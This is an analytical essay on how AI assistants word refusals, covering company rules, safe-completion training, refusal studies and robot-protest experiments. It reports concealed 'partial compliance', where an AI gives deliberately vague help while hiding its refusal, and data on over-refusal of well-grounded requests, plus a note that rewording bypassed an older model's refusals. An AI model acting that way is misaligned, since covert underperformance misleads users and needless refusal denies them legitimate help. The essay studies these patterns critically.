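Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on how their assistants should refuse requests, and researchers have analysed thousands of refusals by these and other companies' models. The rules mostly call for declining without passing judgment, but in most of the refusals the model tells the user that the request is harmful, illegal or wrong. The rules include little about asking the user to respond, and the models seldom ask.

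### An objector who needn't explain

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists habits of an overcautious assistant, including lecturing or moralizing to people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, assuming bad intentions without good cause, and being condescending about what people can handle. Anthropic regards an unhelpful reply as a drawback in itself, not as a safe default.

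When Claude declines, Anthropic wants it to be a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude should tell users what it won't do, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and it shouldn't deliberately do the work badly while pretending to do its best. It doesn't have to give its reasons. Claude would therefore have to tell Martin that it isn't writing the reviews, but could choose whether to mention the owner.

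The image of the conscientious objector suits a harm-prevention refusal better than communicative blame. An objector refuses to fight and has to explain himself if a tribunal asks, but he doesn't ask the recruiting officer to answer for the war. Telling users what Claude won't do, so that they can look elsewhere, also makes more sense for Helen than for Martin, who might find a less scrupulous assistant.

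Anthropic leaves room for Claude to say more. It asks Claude to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome and to care about people outside the conversation, and a sentence about the owner's lost customers would fit both instructions. It is less clear whether that sentence would count as moralizing. Martin didn't ask for ethical guidance, but he did ask for help with something dishonest. The warning against lectures may mainly concern assistants that preach to people with reasonable requests. Anthropic leaves such cases to Claude's judgment. Claude can follow the instruction to decline openly regardless of what Martin thinks of the reviews afterwards.

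### OpenAI's rules on judging and asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and people don't usually expect a tool to ask them to explain themselves.

Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant should refuse to help with something illicit. It may add neutral facts about the law and the likely consequences, or gently suggest an alternative, as long as it doesn't judge the user, talk down to them or shame them for asking. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user enjoys taunting a kid at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to write taunts about someone's identity, then offers to help think up "playful, creative ways to get laughs without putting anyone down". That might well spare the kid, since the user may taunt less with other ways to get laughs. But the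 assistant treats the user's problem as a lack of jokes and never mentions how the taunts affect the kid.

Some of the other approved replies briefly give a moral reason. When asked for a flatmate advert that excludes white people, the assistant says it can't include that restriction because it would be discriminatory, then writes the rest of the advert. When asked for a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS, it says this would be harmful and offers to explain how such propaganda works. So OpenAI accepts a refusal with a reason, but is much less welcoming to the challenge, in which the assistant asks the user to respond to that reason.

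In its account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company and an assistant that begins with ethical questions for the user to consider. OpenAI classes this as a violation. Selling tobacco is legal, so the example doesn't settle what an assistant should ask someone who wants fake reviews. But OpenAI's more general worry does extend to Martin. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

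Another of its rules conflicts with the best way of dealing with Helen. When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should usually assume good intentions and help, and it should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking "Whose phone is it?" would break this rule if Helen's answer determined whether she got help. The rule spares honest users from having to explain themselves. But if the assistant helped everyone who wrote like Helen, it would also help the stalker. If it refused, Helen would have had no chance to explain herself first, unless she had mentioned the funeral in her first message.

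One of OpenAI's examples has little to do with preventing harm. A user says they are building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume. Any calculator can give the answer, but OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse because helping would be an "implicit endorsement" of the plan. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the assistant rejects the plan and then supplies the formula for a sphere's volume. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without mentioning a plan to build one, the assistant should calculate it.

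This resembles the view of blame as protest, according to which rejecting a wrong can matter even if nobody listens. But in the approved refusal, the assistant says only that it can't help calculate quantities for explosives. The user could easily take that for a technical restriction. If the point of refusing is to avoid endorsing the plan, it is odd that the reply contains no hint of an objection to it.

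In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, explaining that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). That difference could also justify more moral guidance, since parents and teachers correct teenagers in ways that would be presumptuous with an adult stranger.

### What safe-completion training rewards

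OpenAI's method for training refusals depends less on the user's intentions than its rule about the bomb would suggest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance." OpenAI's older model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. It had learned to judge requests by the user's apparent intent, so rewording the request was enough to get dangerous instructions.

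Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead. The model first learns from example replies that answer fully, give only general and safe information, or politely decline with a brief reason and an alternative. It then trains on more requests, and each reply receives a safety score, *s*, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for none, and a helpfulness score, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* multiplied by *s*. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and goals with good alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal.

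With invented scores, four replies to Martin might compare like this:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the six reviews | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Declines without a reason | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Declines and asks what he would say to the owner | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Declines with a reason and offers a letter to the council | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Training on such scores would make the model more likely to give reasons and less likely to simply refuse. The challenge could score higher if whoever designed the scoring thought that moral reflection served Martin's wellbeing. But the scores depend only on his request and the assistant's final reply, so the reward would be the same whether he wrote back that he was ashamed of himself or closed the window. The method can therefore teach an assistant to write something that looks like an invitation to answer, but it doesn't reward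 the assistant for getting an answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions gave safer replies to requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful, and did about as well on plainly malicious ones. It was also more helpful. If a refusal is only meant to prevent harm, these results count as successes, and the tests didn't need to follow users any further.

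OpenAI's policy makes an exception for users who announce that they mean to do harm. If a user writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should courteously decline and end the discussion, even if it would give anyone else the same general information. Blame is more appropriate here than in almost any other case, since there is hardly any risk of a mistaken accusation. Ending the discussion may be the safest course with someone dangerous, but it also means the assistant never asks what led them to this.

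### When the model is the one abused

Users sometimes direct their cruelty at the assistant itself. Boyd (2025), in *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?*, mentions a customer who ordered 18,000 waters from Taco Bell's drive-through chatbot and temporarily crashed it. In 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The models were meant to do this as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, and not when users might be about to harm themselves or others. The user can't send new messages in a closed conversation but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message.

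Anthropic's rule against sustained and needless cruelty towards its models took effect in November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026), the rule covers only extreme cases, so people may still lose their temper with Claude, write grim fiction with it or study how it responds to abuse.

Whether these measures prevent any harm depends largely on whether Claude can be harmed. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about its models' moral status. Boyd sees no good reason to think that chatbots are conscious or can suffer, and thinks that crashing an unwelcome one may be "a righteous expression of indignation". If he is right about suffering, ending the conversation doesn't protect Claude from anything. It might still give the user less practice at cruelty, but not much less if the user can immediately open a new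 chat.

Ending a conversation is also a natural form of protest, like walking out of a room. Claude is itself the target here, unlike in Martin's case, so by ending the conversation it could be protesting on its own behalf, if it has moral standing to defend. If it doesn't, the protest is at most Anthropic's, and the company can make it more clearly by publishing a rule.

Neither measure gives the user much opportunity to respond. A call-centre worker who says "Please stop swearing or I'll have to hang up" gives the caller a chance to apologize, and Claude's attempts at redirection can do the same. Once the conversation is over, the user can't reply there but can edit an earlier message and carry on, which is a kind of compliance that requires no acknowledgment.

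An account ban can lead to an exchange more easily than a closed chat can, because the people who imposed it can defend it and consider an appeal. Someone whose account Anthropic closed might explain that they were testing a chatbot for a novel about a torturer. If a person at the company read the explanation and could restore the account, the company would be treating the user as answerable for their conduct in a way that it doesn't when a chat is simply closed.

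OpenAI has a different rule for conversations about mental health, which the assistant "should never change or quit". A user in despair may be abusive too. Anthropic allows for this with an exception for people at risk, but Claude has to judge from a few lines of angry text who is at risk.

### What sixteen models wrote

Li and colleagues collected 3,200 replies that show how assistants refuse in practice. They took 132 of their 200 requests from a safety benchmark and the rest from real conversations. They coded 100 replies by hand, then had another model, GPT-5.5, code the full set.

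Their scheme has three layers. Coders first record whether a reply does all, part or none of what the user asked. If it does none of it, they record the main reason it gives. They then note features of the wording, such as an apology, criticism of the request or an offer to do something else. About 77 percent of the replies did none of the task, and they gave these reasons:

| Main reason | Share of refusals | Typical wording in the codebook |
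|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." |
| No substantive reason | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| The assistant's own rules | 6% | "It goes against my programming" |
| Inability | 1% | "I do not have sufficient information" |

The ethics category includes illegality, so a warning that Martin could be fined for fake reviews would count as an ethical reason even if it appealed only to his financial interest. The share of refusals that gave a distinctly moral reason is therefore probably below 70 percent. Models also varied a great deal in the reasons they gave. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92 percent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its own.

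The models did little to soften their refusals. They said outright that they wouldn't do the task in nine in ten refusals, and never used a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this." OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. Some of this decline is an improvement, since telling a stalker "I'm sorry, but I can't help you find her address" is too polite. But an apology can also suggest that the user did nothing wrong by asking, so Helen would notice its absence more than a stalker would.

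In a linguistic analysis of chatbot refusals, Zappavigna examined how apology and criticism work together. She found that the refusals opened contritely but tended to raise the stakes in the relationship with the user, expressing disapproval throughout the reply rather than in a single word. Her findings suggest that an opening apology doesn't cancel the reproach that follows. If so, the newer models in Li and colleagues' study still reproach users, even though they no longer apologize.

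The figures for open criticism are more reliable than those for implied criticism. GPT-5.5's judgments about whether a reply openly called the request wrong matched the human coders' fairly well. It did worse on replies that only implied criticism by recommending something morally better, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, found just 6 of the 20 such replies that the human coders had marked. The overall pattern held when 13 of the models received a partly new set of 262 requests.

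### Concern that accuses

OpenAI instructs its models to avoid any judgment in mental health conversations. In Li and colleagues' study, roughly 40 percent of self-harm refusals presented the request as wrong, which seems inconsistent with that rule. But "harmful" was among the words the coders looked for, so some of these replies may have been closer to warnings than to moral criticism. The two can be hard to distinguish. When a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without anyone noticing, the assistant in OpenAI's approved reply says that this is "not a healthy or sustainable solution". A worried doctor might say the same thing, but an ashamed patient might still hear it as blame.

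A kind response can also imply an accusation, as when a model answers a request for violence with advice to see a therapist. In another case from Li and colleagues, a user asked for Telegram chatrooms that share child sexual abuse images. Claude Opus 4.6 refused, and added that if the user was struggling with attraction to children, a helpline could offer confidential support. Refusals expressed sympathy or concern in 23 percent of cases involving sex crimes and 8 percent of those involving hate.

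The word "if" makes such a reply sound tentative, but mentioning the helpline implies that the description might fit the user. The disapproval shifts from the request to the kind of person who would make it, which is harder to answer. Users can justify a request they are told is wrong, but if they are told they may be ill, they can only deny it, and that is weak evidence because people who are ill often deny it too. This fits what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which the user is seen as someone to treat.

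Treating the user as ill may be right for this request, because a helpline might stop someone from abusing a child, which matters far more than sparing the user's feelings. Suggesting illness is harder to defend when it replaces an objection. OpenAI's approved reply to "I want to shoot someone" says that talking to someone they trust might help if the user feels angry or overwhelmed, but it doesn't say that shooting people is wrong. Most users who write this are probably venting and don't need to be told that. But a user who had a particular person in mind would learn only that the assistant was worried about his mood.

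### Users who have already given their reasons

Few people would defend the requests in Li and colleagues' study, but most of those in *Blind Refusal*, by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, came with a good reason. The researchers used a model to generate 1,290 messages in which a user asks for help getting round a rule and describes the circumstances. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from a body with no right to impose it, was applied unfairly, or deserved an exception. The rest involved fair rules, for comparison.

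The researchers sent the messages to 18 model configurations from seven families. The models gave usable help in 24.6 percent of cases where the user had good grounds for breaking the rule, and in 4.2 percent of cases where the rule was fair. In the other cases, they refused outright or offered sympathy, general information or advice about official channels.

In 57.5 percent of the cases with good grounds, the models discussed what was wrong with the rule or why the user might deserve an exception. But they were only slightly more likely to help when they did. The published percentages imply that they helped in about 26 percent of the cases where they discussed the problem and about 23 percent of those where they didn't. The true difference may be larger, because the model that coded the replies marked them as discussing the problem more often than human reviewers did.

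A model can agree that a rule is unjust and still have a good reason not to help, for example if the workaround is dangerous or would expose the user to prosecution. The model used to code the replies found such a separate harm in around 70 percent of the unhelpful ones, though the researchers think it overcounted. But danger doesn't explain every refusal, because the models still declined 59.6 percent of the time when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

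A model that helps more often is not necessarily more responsive to the user's reasons. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the well-founded requests, but also with 33.5 percent of the requests to evade fair rules. That gap of 24.5 points is only slightly wider than the average of about 20. The versions of GPT-5.4 helped with at most 10.8 percent of the well-founded requests.

If explanations like the tenant's almost never change the outcome, it would be more honest for an assistant not to ask users to justify themselves.

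### Why the refusals sound sterner than the rules

The gap between the rules and the transcripts may come partly from the choice of requests. Nearly all of Li and colleagues' requests were for something harmful, and saying that a bomb could kill people is not the kind of lecture Anthropic warns against. A fairer test of the rules on moralizing would use reasonable requests that only sound suspicious, like Helen's.

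Training may also have fallen short of the rules, particularly because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It is easier to check whether models follow the company's stated direction on refusals than on tone. When Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues, GPT-5 refused on fewer topics than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had said it would.

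*SpecEval* (2025), an earlier audit, gave a more favourable picture of tone. It tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' written rules and found that OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgmental refusals. Its main results used a company's own model to judge whether that company's models followed its rules, and a model may fail to flag a preachy tone that it would have used itself. The audit also came early in a shift in OpenAI's refusals, which were more apologetic when GPT-4o was new and had become more openly critical by GPT-5.3. GPT-4o usually gave no reason for refusing, so it had fewer chances to sound judgmental.

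Safe-completion training might have contributed to that change, though nobody has shown this. It rewards well-reasoned refusals, and the obvious reason to refuse a harmful request is that it is harmful. An assistant that learned to say so every time would sound moralistic, even if its developers had only wanted it to be more informative. Li and colleagues similarly ask whether companies removed the missing apologies on purpose or lost them while pursuing something else.

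### Whether a moral reason asks for an answer

These studies coded or interpreted what models wrote and didn't measure how users reacted, so they can't show whether anyone felt ashamed, argued back or tried another chatbot. Users' ratings of different refusal styles come from separate experiments. The text still shows something about what the assistants were asking of people.

A sentence can demand a response without being a question. "Get off my foot" does, and "The owner would lose customers over meals that nobody ate" might too, if someone says it to Martin just after he asks for the reviews. Other moral sentences are barely addressed to anyone. Li and colleagues have a separate code for general principles, such as "It is important to respect every individual." Martin could fully agree with that without noticing that it applied to the café. So ethical wording alone doesn't show whether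 the assistant is seeking a response from him.

In Li and colleagues' data, 55 percent of refusals ended with an offer to help with something else, and 39 percent provided an alternative. Suppose a waiter says, "We don't serve foie gras, because of how they treat the geese. Can I get you the soup?" The diner has heard a moral reason, but he only has to answer the question about soup. He can still bring up the geese, and the waiter may be happy to discuss them. Similarly, when an assistant tells Martin about the owner and then asks whether he would like a letter to the council, it gives him a reason to think about and an easier question to answer.

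Li and colleagues coded only the assistant's first reply to each request. A follow-up study could test whether the assistant was open to an answer by having Martin write back that the vans wake his children at five. Researchers could then record whether the assistant discussed the vans, repeated that fake reviews are dishonest, or asked again about the letter.

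## Experiments on how refusals are worded

Several studies have measured how people react to differently worded refusals. Most varied how much the assistant explained or what it offered instead, then asked people how satisfied they were. The results are therefore more useful for refusing politely than for getting a user to acknowledge that his plan is wrong.

### Asking with a borrowed motive

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: brief with no reason given, factual, diverting and opinionated. One of their two studies covered things the model was unable to do, and the other covered things its makers' policies ruled out. Participants found the brief denials the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked the diverting ones.

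Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their five reply types from that study. A direct refusal just declines, an explanation-based refusal adds a reason, and a redirection declines but offers something related. They added partial compliance and used full compliance for comparison.

The study's 480 American participants each had eight short exchanges, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. Before each exchange, the participant read a question and a motive for asking it. For example, the question "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" came with either an innocent motive, to rescue a relative's photos and messages, or a malicious one, to expose someone else's private conversations. The participant then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

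Everyone received full help four times and each kind of refusal once. For some participants, the chatbot helped when the motive was innocent and refused when it was malicious. For the rest, it did the reverse. The published results imply these average ratings:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Perceived transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
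| Explanation-based refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Giving a reason for a refusal made it seem much more transparent but reduced frustration by only about half a point. That makes sense, because someone who wanted deleted messages still didn't have them.

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half, measured relative to full compliance. Compared with that baseline, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. The frustration rating fell by about a third, from 5.15 to 3.41.

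Participants also rated how bothered, hurt or distressed they felt about how the chatbot handled the request. This was the study's closest measure of resentment, although a person can feel hurt without thinking anyone has wronged them. The average rating was 3.46 after a direct refusal, 3.08 after a refusal that gave a reason and 1.88 after full compliance.

### Participants with malicious motives

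The participant's motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. How well the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most, though saying that a reply was what you expected is close to saying that you were satisfied with it. The analysis also controlled for how far participants thought the chatbot should have complied, which is one way motive could affect satisfaction. But motive mattered just as little in a simpler analysis of how ethically appropriate the replies seemed, where it explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation and the type of reply explained about 22 percent.

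Zheng and colleagues also conclude that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than those with innocent ones, but their own figures don't support this. They base the conclusion on how each refusal type interacted with motive, but their model also includes a separate penalty for replies that didn't suit the motive. Among participants who were refused, that penalty applied to all those with innocent motives and none with malicious ones, so comparing the two groups requires adding the effects together.

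Satisfaction after a direct refusal was about 0.7 points higher with a malicious motive than with an innocent one. The difference was about 0.6 points for a refusal with a reason, 0.2 for redirection, and practically zero for partial compliance. These results fit the ordinary expectation that Helen would mind a refusal more than a stalker would.

Participants with malicious motives still rated full help as more ethically appropriate than a refusal with a reason, by about one point on the same calculation. The researchers had chosen questions that looked harmless, including "How do vaccines work?" A chatbot that won't explain vaccines seems broken even to someone who plans to spread lies about them, so the ratings don't necessarily show that wrongdoers think they are entitled to assistance.

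Martin's request is different because the dishonesty is in the request itself. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write their own requests, see two models' replies and choose the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds were generally unpopular, but less so when the request was highly sensitive, for example if it involved something illegal.

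### Help that hides a refusal

Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They told GPT-4o not to mention refusing anything, and compared the result to ordinary politeness. People do often behave this way. For example, someone invited to a dull party might say that December is always busy.

Participants rated these replies as slightly more transparent than refusals that openly gave a reason. They were rating how transparent the replies seemed, and people who haven't noticed that something is missing have little reason to give a low rating. Outside the experiment, they might notice when they tried to use the answer. For example, Martin might read three paragraphs about what makes restaurant reviews persuasive and conclude that the assistant is bad at writing them.

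The assistant would have encouraged that false belief. Anthropic's rule that Claude shouldn't secretly do a worse job forbids this kind of reply, but Dai and colleagues found that refusals implying some compliance are increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. Some users dislike these refusals once they learn to recognize them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed a woman who used chatbots for emotional support and had come to prefer blunt refusals to "camouflaged" ones, because with a blunt refusal she at least knew that something she had said had caused it.

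Hidden partial compliance can prevent harm, since the café is safe if Martin gets bored and gives up. But it can't be communicative blame, because Martin can't respond to an objection he doesn't know about. In fact, if Ruth answered his request with general tips on writing reviews, he would reasonably assume that she didn't mind the plan.

An assistant could give the same general help openly, by telling Martin that it won't invent customers but can explain what diners look for in a review. The closest response type in Zheng and colleagues' study was redirection, which scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction than partial compliance. But the redirections also differed in what they offered, so the gap doesn't show how much people disliked being told that the chatbot was refusing.

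### Explaining a refusal and blaming the user

An assistant can explain a refusal without blaming the user. If Helen asks for help unlocking a phone, it could say, "I can't help with locked phones, because I can't check who owns them." Saying "Shame on you" instead would criticize her without giving a reason.

A moral reason in a refusal can explain the assistant's policy, as in "False reviews can ruin a café," or criticize Martin, as in "You'd be lying about her to get your own way." Li and colleagues coded reasons and criticism separately.

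The experiments have mostly tested explanations. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the sample explanation that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities". This is a moral reason, but it concerns what somebody might do. The chatbot didn't know the participants' motives when it wrote its replies, so it could hardly have said more.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested explanations for refusals that had no moral content. Their 599 participants each judged 18 replies to general-knowledge questions, from a system that refused often, occasionally or never. When the system explained a refusal, it said it had found too little information or its sources conflicted. These explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. So an explanation without a moral appeal can help, but it may stop helping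 when a user has heard it too often.

Pasch found that ordinary replies won 36 percent of their comparisons, refusals on technical grounds won 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. These results don't isolate the effect of blame. He classified refusals by the kind of concern behind them, so the 8 percent covers both lectures and bare refusals. His example of an ethical refusal, given in reply to a question about hacking, is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which contains no criticism.

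In another of his categories, replies raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task anyway. These won 38 percent of their comparisons, about the same as ordinary replies, so people may not mind a moral remark much if they also get what they asked for. But there were only 1,235 such replies, and they answered different requests from the refusals, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the remark.

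Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) came closer to varying the tone of criticism. Their chatbot gave 158 participants feedback meant to change their behaviour. The feedback was direct, polite, or worded with apparent slips that revealed the intended behaviour. Polite feedback produced less anger and less of a feeling that the chatbot was threatening participants' freedom. Anger and perceived threat are both signs of *reactance*, the urge to resist a message that seems to limit one's choices. The experiment didn't test blame within a refusal, because no participant had asked for help with something wrong.

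| Study | What differed between the replies | Did criticism of the user vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Wester and colleagues | Style of denial | Perhaps, in the opinionated style |
| Pasch | Ethical or technical grounds | Not separately from the grounds |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reason, alternative or vague help | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Reason and frequency of refusals | No |
| Cox and colleagues | Directness of feedback | In tone, but without a refusal |

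Zheng and colleagues' reply types include no equivalent of the opinionated denial. None of these studies compared the same refusal and offer of help with and without a sentence criticizing the request. A designer would need this comparison to choose between the refusal with a reason and the challenge.

### Refusals that feel like blame

Users can feel blamed even when the assistant hasn't criticized them. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user said she felt shame both when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate and when it said only "I can't talk about that". Another user had mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. When the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, he felt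 that it was no longer on his side.

These users preferred wording that attributed the limitation to the system. One praised the companion app Replika for apologizing that it was still learning how to discuss a topic. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, recommend similar wording. They argue that suddenly ending an emotional conversation can itself cause harm, much as a therapist can harm a patient by stopping treatment without warning. Their proposed script includes the line "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." They present this as a design hypothesis and do not test it experimentally.

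The line would suit the man who gets tired after one drink. If the assistant said it to Martin, it would be untrue, because his request would be the reason for the refusal. The assistant would also be telling him that he had nothing to answer for. A designer can't simply take wording meant for people who have done nothing wrong and use it for every refusal.

One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees asked a chatbot for support in an online conflict and felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused, because it was supposed to be on the user's side. Feeling betrayed is closer to resentment than to frustration, since it implies that the chatbot owed the user loyalty. One of the professionals suggested that the chatbot acknowledge the user's feelings before declining.

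Tang and colleagues took the scenarios for their survey from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. So the study is good evidence that a neutral refusal can feel like an accusation, but not of how often it does.

### Why satisfaction can't settle the matter

A participant who pretends to want someone's private messages can judge whether a reply sounds rude, but will find it much harder to feel ashamed of a plan they read on a screen a minute ago. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether people stayed in their assigned roles. Even participants who did would have had nothing to put right, because they hadn't wronged a real neighbour.

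Each exchange also ended after the chatbot's answer, so participants couldn't dispute its reason or rephrase their request. The survey covered whether people would use the chatbot again, but not whether they had understood its reason, thought it applied to them, or would now drop the plan. The study therefore didn't measure compliance, uptake, or acknowledgment.

Asking people right after a refusal may also miss a later change of mind. Respondents in Tang and colleagues' study rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term effects (4.07 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful). One interviewee was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing".

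The main problem is that satisfaction measures neither acknowledgment nor harm prevention, and better timing wouldn't solve it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people were happiest when the chatbot did what they asked, even if their motive was malicious. If satisfaction were the standard, the assistant should write Martin's six reviews. Nahar and colleagues' participants were likewise more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly reports that people preferred flattering models that left them less willing to repair a conflict.

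Zheng and colleagues also tested reward models, which score replies during training, and found that these often ranked partial compliance last. They regard this mismatch with users' preferences as a fault in training. They may be right, but if developers trained reward models to prefer whatever users rated highest, the models would favour full compliance with everyone.

User satisfaction matters indirectly to harm prevention if annoyed users take their requests elsewhere, but these experiments didn't check whether they do. The satisfaction ratings are even less useful to someone who wants the user's acknowledgment, because remorse is supposed to be unpleasant. Low ratings don't show that users felt remorse, since users also give them to rude or mistaken assistants.

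Martin might rate a refusal 6 out of 7 because the letter to the council was excellent, and never think about the owner. He might rate the challenge 2 out of 7 and then take down a review he posted last night. A researcher could tell which reply had worked only by finding out what happened to the reviews and what Martin now thinks he owes the owner.

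## Experiments in which machines rebuke people

Robotics researchers have measured effects that satisfaction ratings leave out, such as whether people abandon an order after a robot objects to it. Most of their experiments predate current language models. The robots recited lines the researchers had written, often in a video, so participants could not argue with them and get a sensible answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how people first react to a machine's objection than of how any conversation afterward would go.

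### A question that sounds like consent

A man tells a robot to knock over the computer. There are two in the room, so the robot asks whether he means the one on the left or the right. It hasn't agreed to anything, but most people would take the question as a sign that it was willing.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed this exchange to people online. They first told participants that robots shouldn't deliberately damage anyone's property, and played a video in which one of the computers had been running a colleague's experiment all night. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. They rated both again after hearing the robot ask which computer the man meant. A control group heard the same question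 about *inspecting* a computer, in case ratings changed merely because people were answering twice.

After the question about knocking one over, participants found the act more permissible and thought the robot would too. Zhu and colleagues describe the same result in related studies, where the order was "Destroy the computer" and some participants only read or imagined the exchange.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers ask only for information they need. A robot that would refuse whichever action the user meant doesn't need to ask, so asking implies that it would be willing to do one of them. Refusing afterward doesn't fully correct that impression. For example, if a robot asks whether you want it to punch Alice or Bob and then refuses to punch Alice, it still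 implies that it might punch Bob.

Their solution is a program that checks every possible meaning of an order before the robot replies. If the rules forbid all of them, the robot explains why it can't comply. If they allow several, it asks which one the person meant. If they allow only one, it assumes the person meant that one and says so. For example, if someone tells the robot to fetch "the vase" when one vase is plastic and the other is too fragile to move, it fetches the plastic one and explains why it left the other.

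To test the program, they recruited 81 people and analysed the answers of 80. In the video, a man arrives at an empty office, decides he deserves a bonus and asks the robot to steal the cash box. One group saw the robot ask whether he meant the green box or the red one. The other group saw it reply that it couldn't steal either box because stealing is a forbidden action.

| Compared with the question, the refusal led people to | Bayes factor |
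|---|---|
| consider the theft less permissible | 18.7 |
| think the robot would consider it less permissible | 12,924.4 |
| find the reply more appropriate | 7,691.4 |
| rate the robot as more intelligent | 797.6 |

A Bayes factor of 18.7 means that the data were 18.7 times as likely if the refusal had this effect as if it had none. It measures the strength of the evidence, so even a very large factor doesn't show that opinions changed much. The evidence that the refusal affected what people thought of the robot was much stronger than the evidence that it affected what they thought of stealing.

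Nobody rated the theft before watching, so the refusal may have strengthened people's objection to stealing, or the question may have weakened it. Jackson and Williams accept both readings. A third group that saw the request and no reply would have helped distinguish the two.

These experiments measured onlookers' moral judgments, but not any of the four responses a user might have. The researchers thought it would be unethical to make participants ask a robot for something they believed was immoral, so no participant could drop a plan, admit a wrong or resent being rebuked.

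In the café case, the finding suggests that an assistant should not answer as if nothing were wrong. If it asked Martin whether the six customers should sound angry or disappointed, it would seem to approve of the request, even if it refused a moment later. "I can't help with that" doesn't imply any willingness, so the finding gives little support for adding a moral reason to a refusal that is already clear.

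### Robots that protest

In an experiment that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz published in 2014, participants had to order a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, including one that it had just built. The robot objected and showed distress. Briggs and Scheutz measured how often people completed the task, and according to Zhu and colleagues, such protests persuaded some people to abandon it.

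This is compliance, since people dropped what they had set out to do, but their reasons are less clear. Some may have decided that knocking down the tower was wrong, while others may have pitied the robot or found the scene embarrassing. The robot was also defending its own tower, whereas an assistant that objected to Martin's request would be defending the café owner's interests.

A robot may not need a humanoid body for its protests to affect people. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) compared a small humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one, both of which protested verbally. Their initial results showed no significant difference in how people behaved or how much agency they attributed to the robots, though a null result from an early analysis can't rule out a modest difference. The robots in these first studies spoke aloud, so people may have been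 responding to the voice rather than the words. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz reported evidence that a protest in words can be useful even when it isn't spoken. This makes the research more relevant to chatbots, which usually object in writing.

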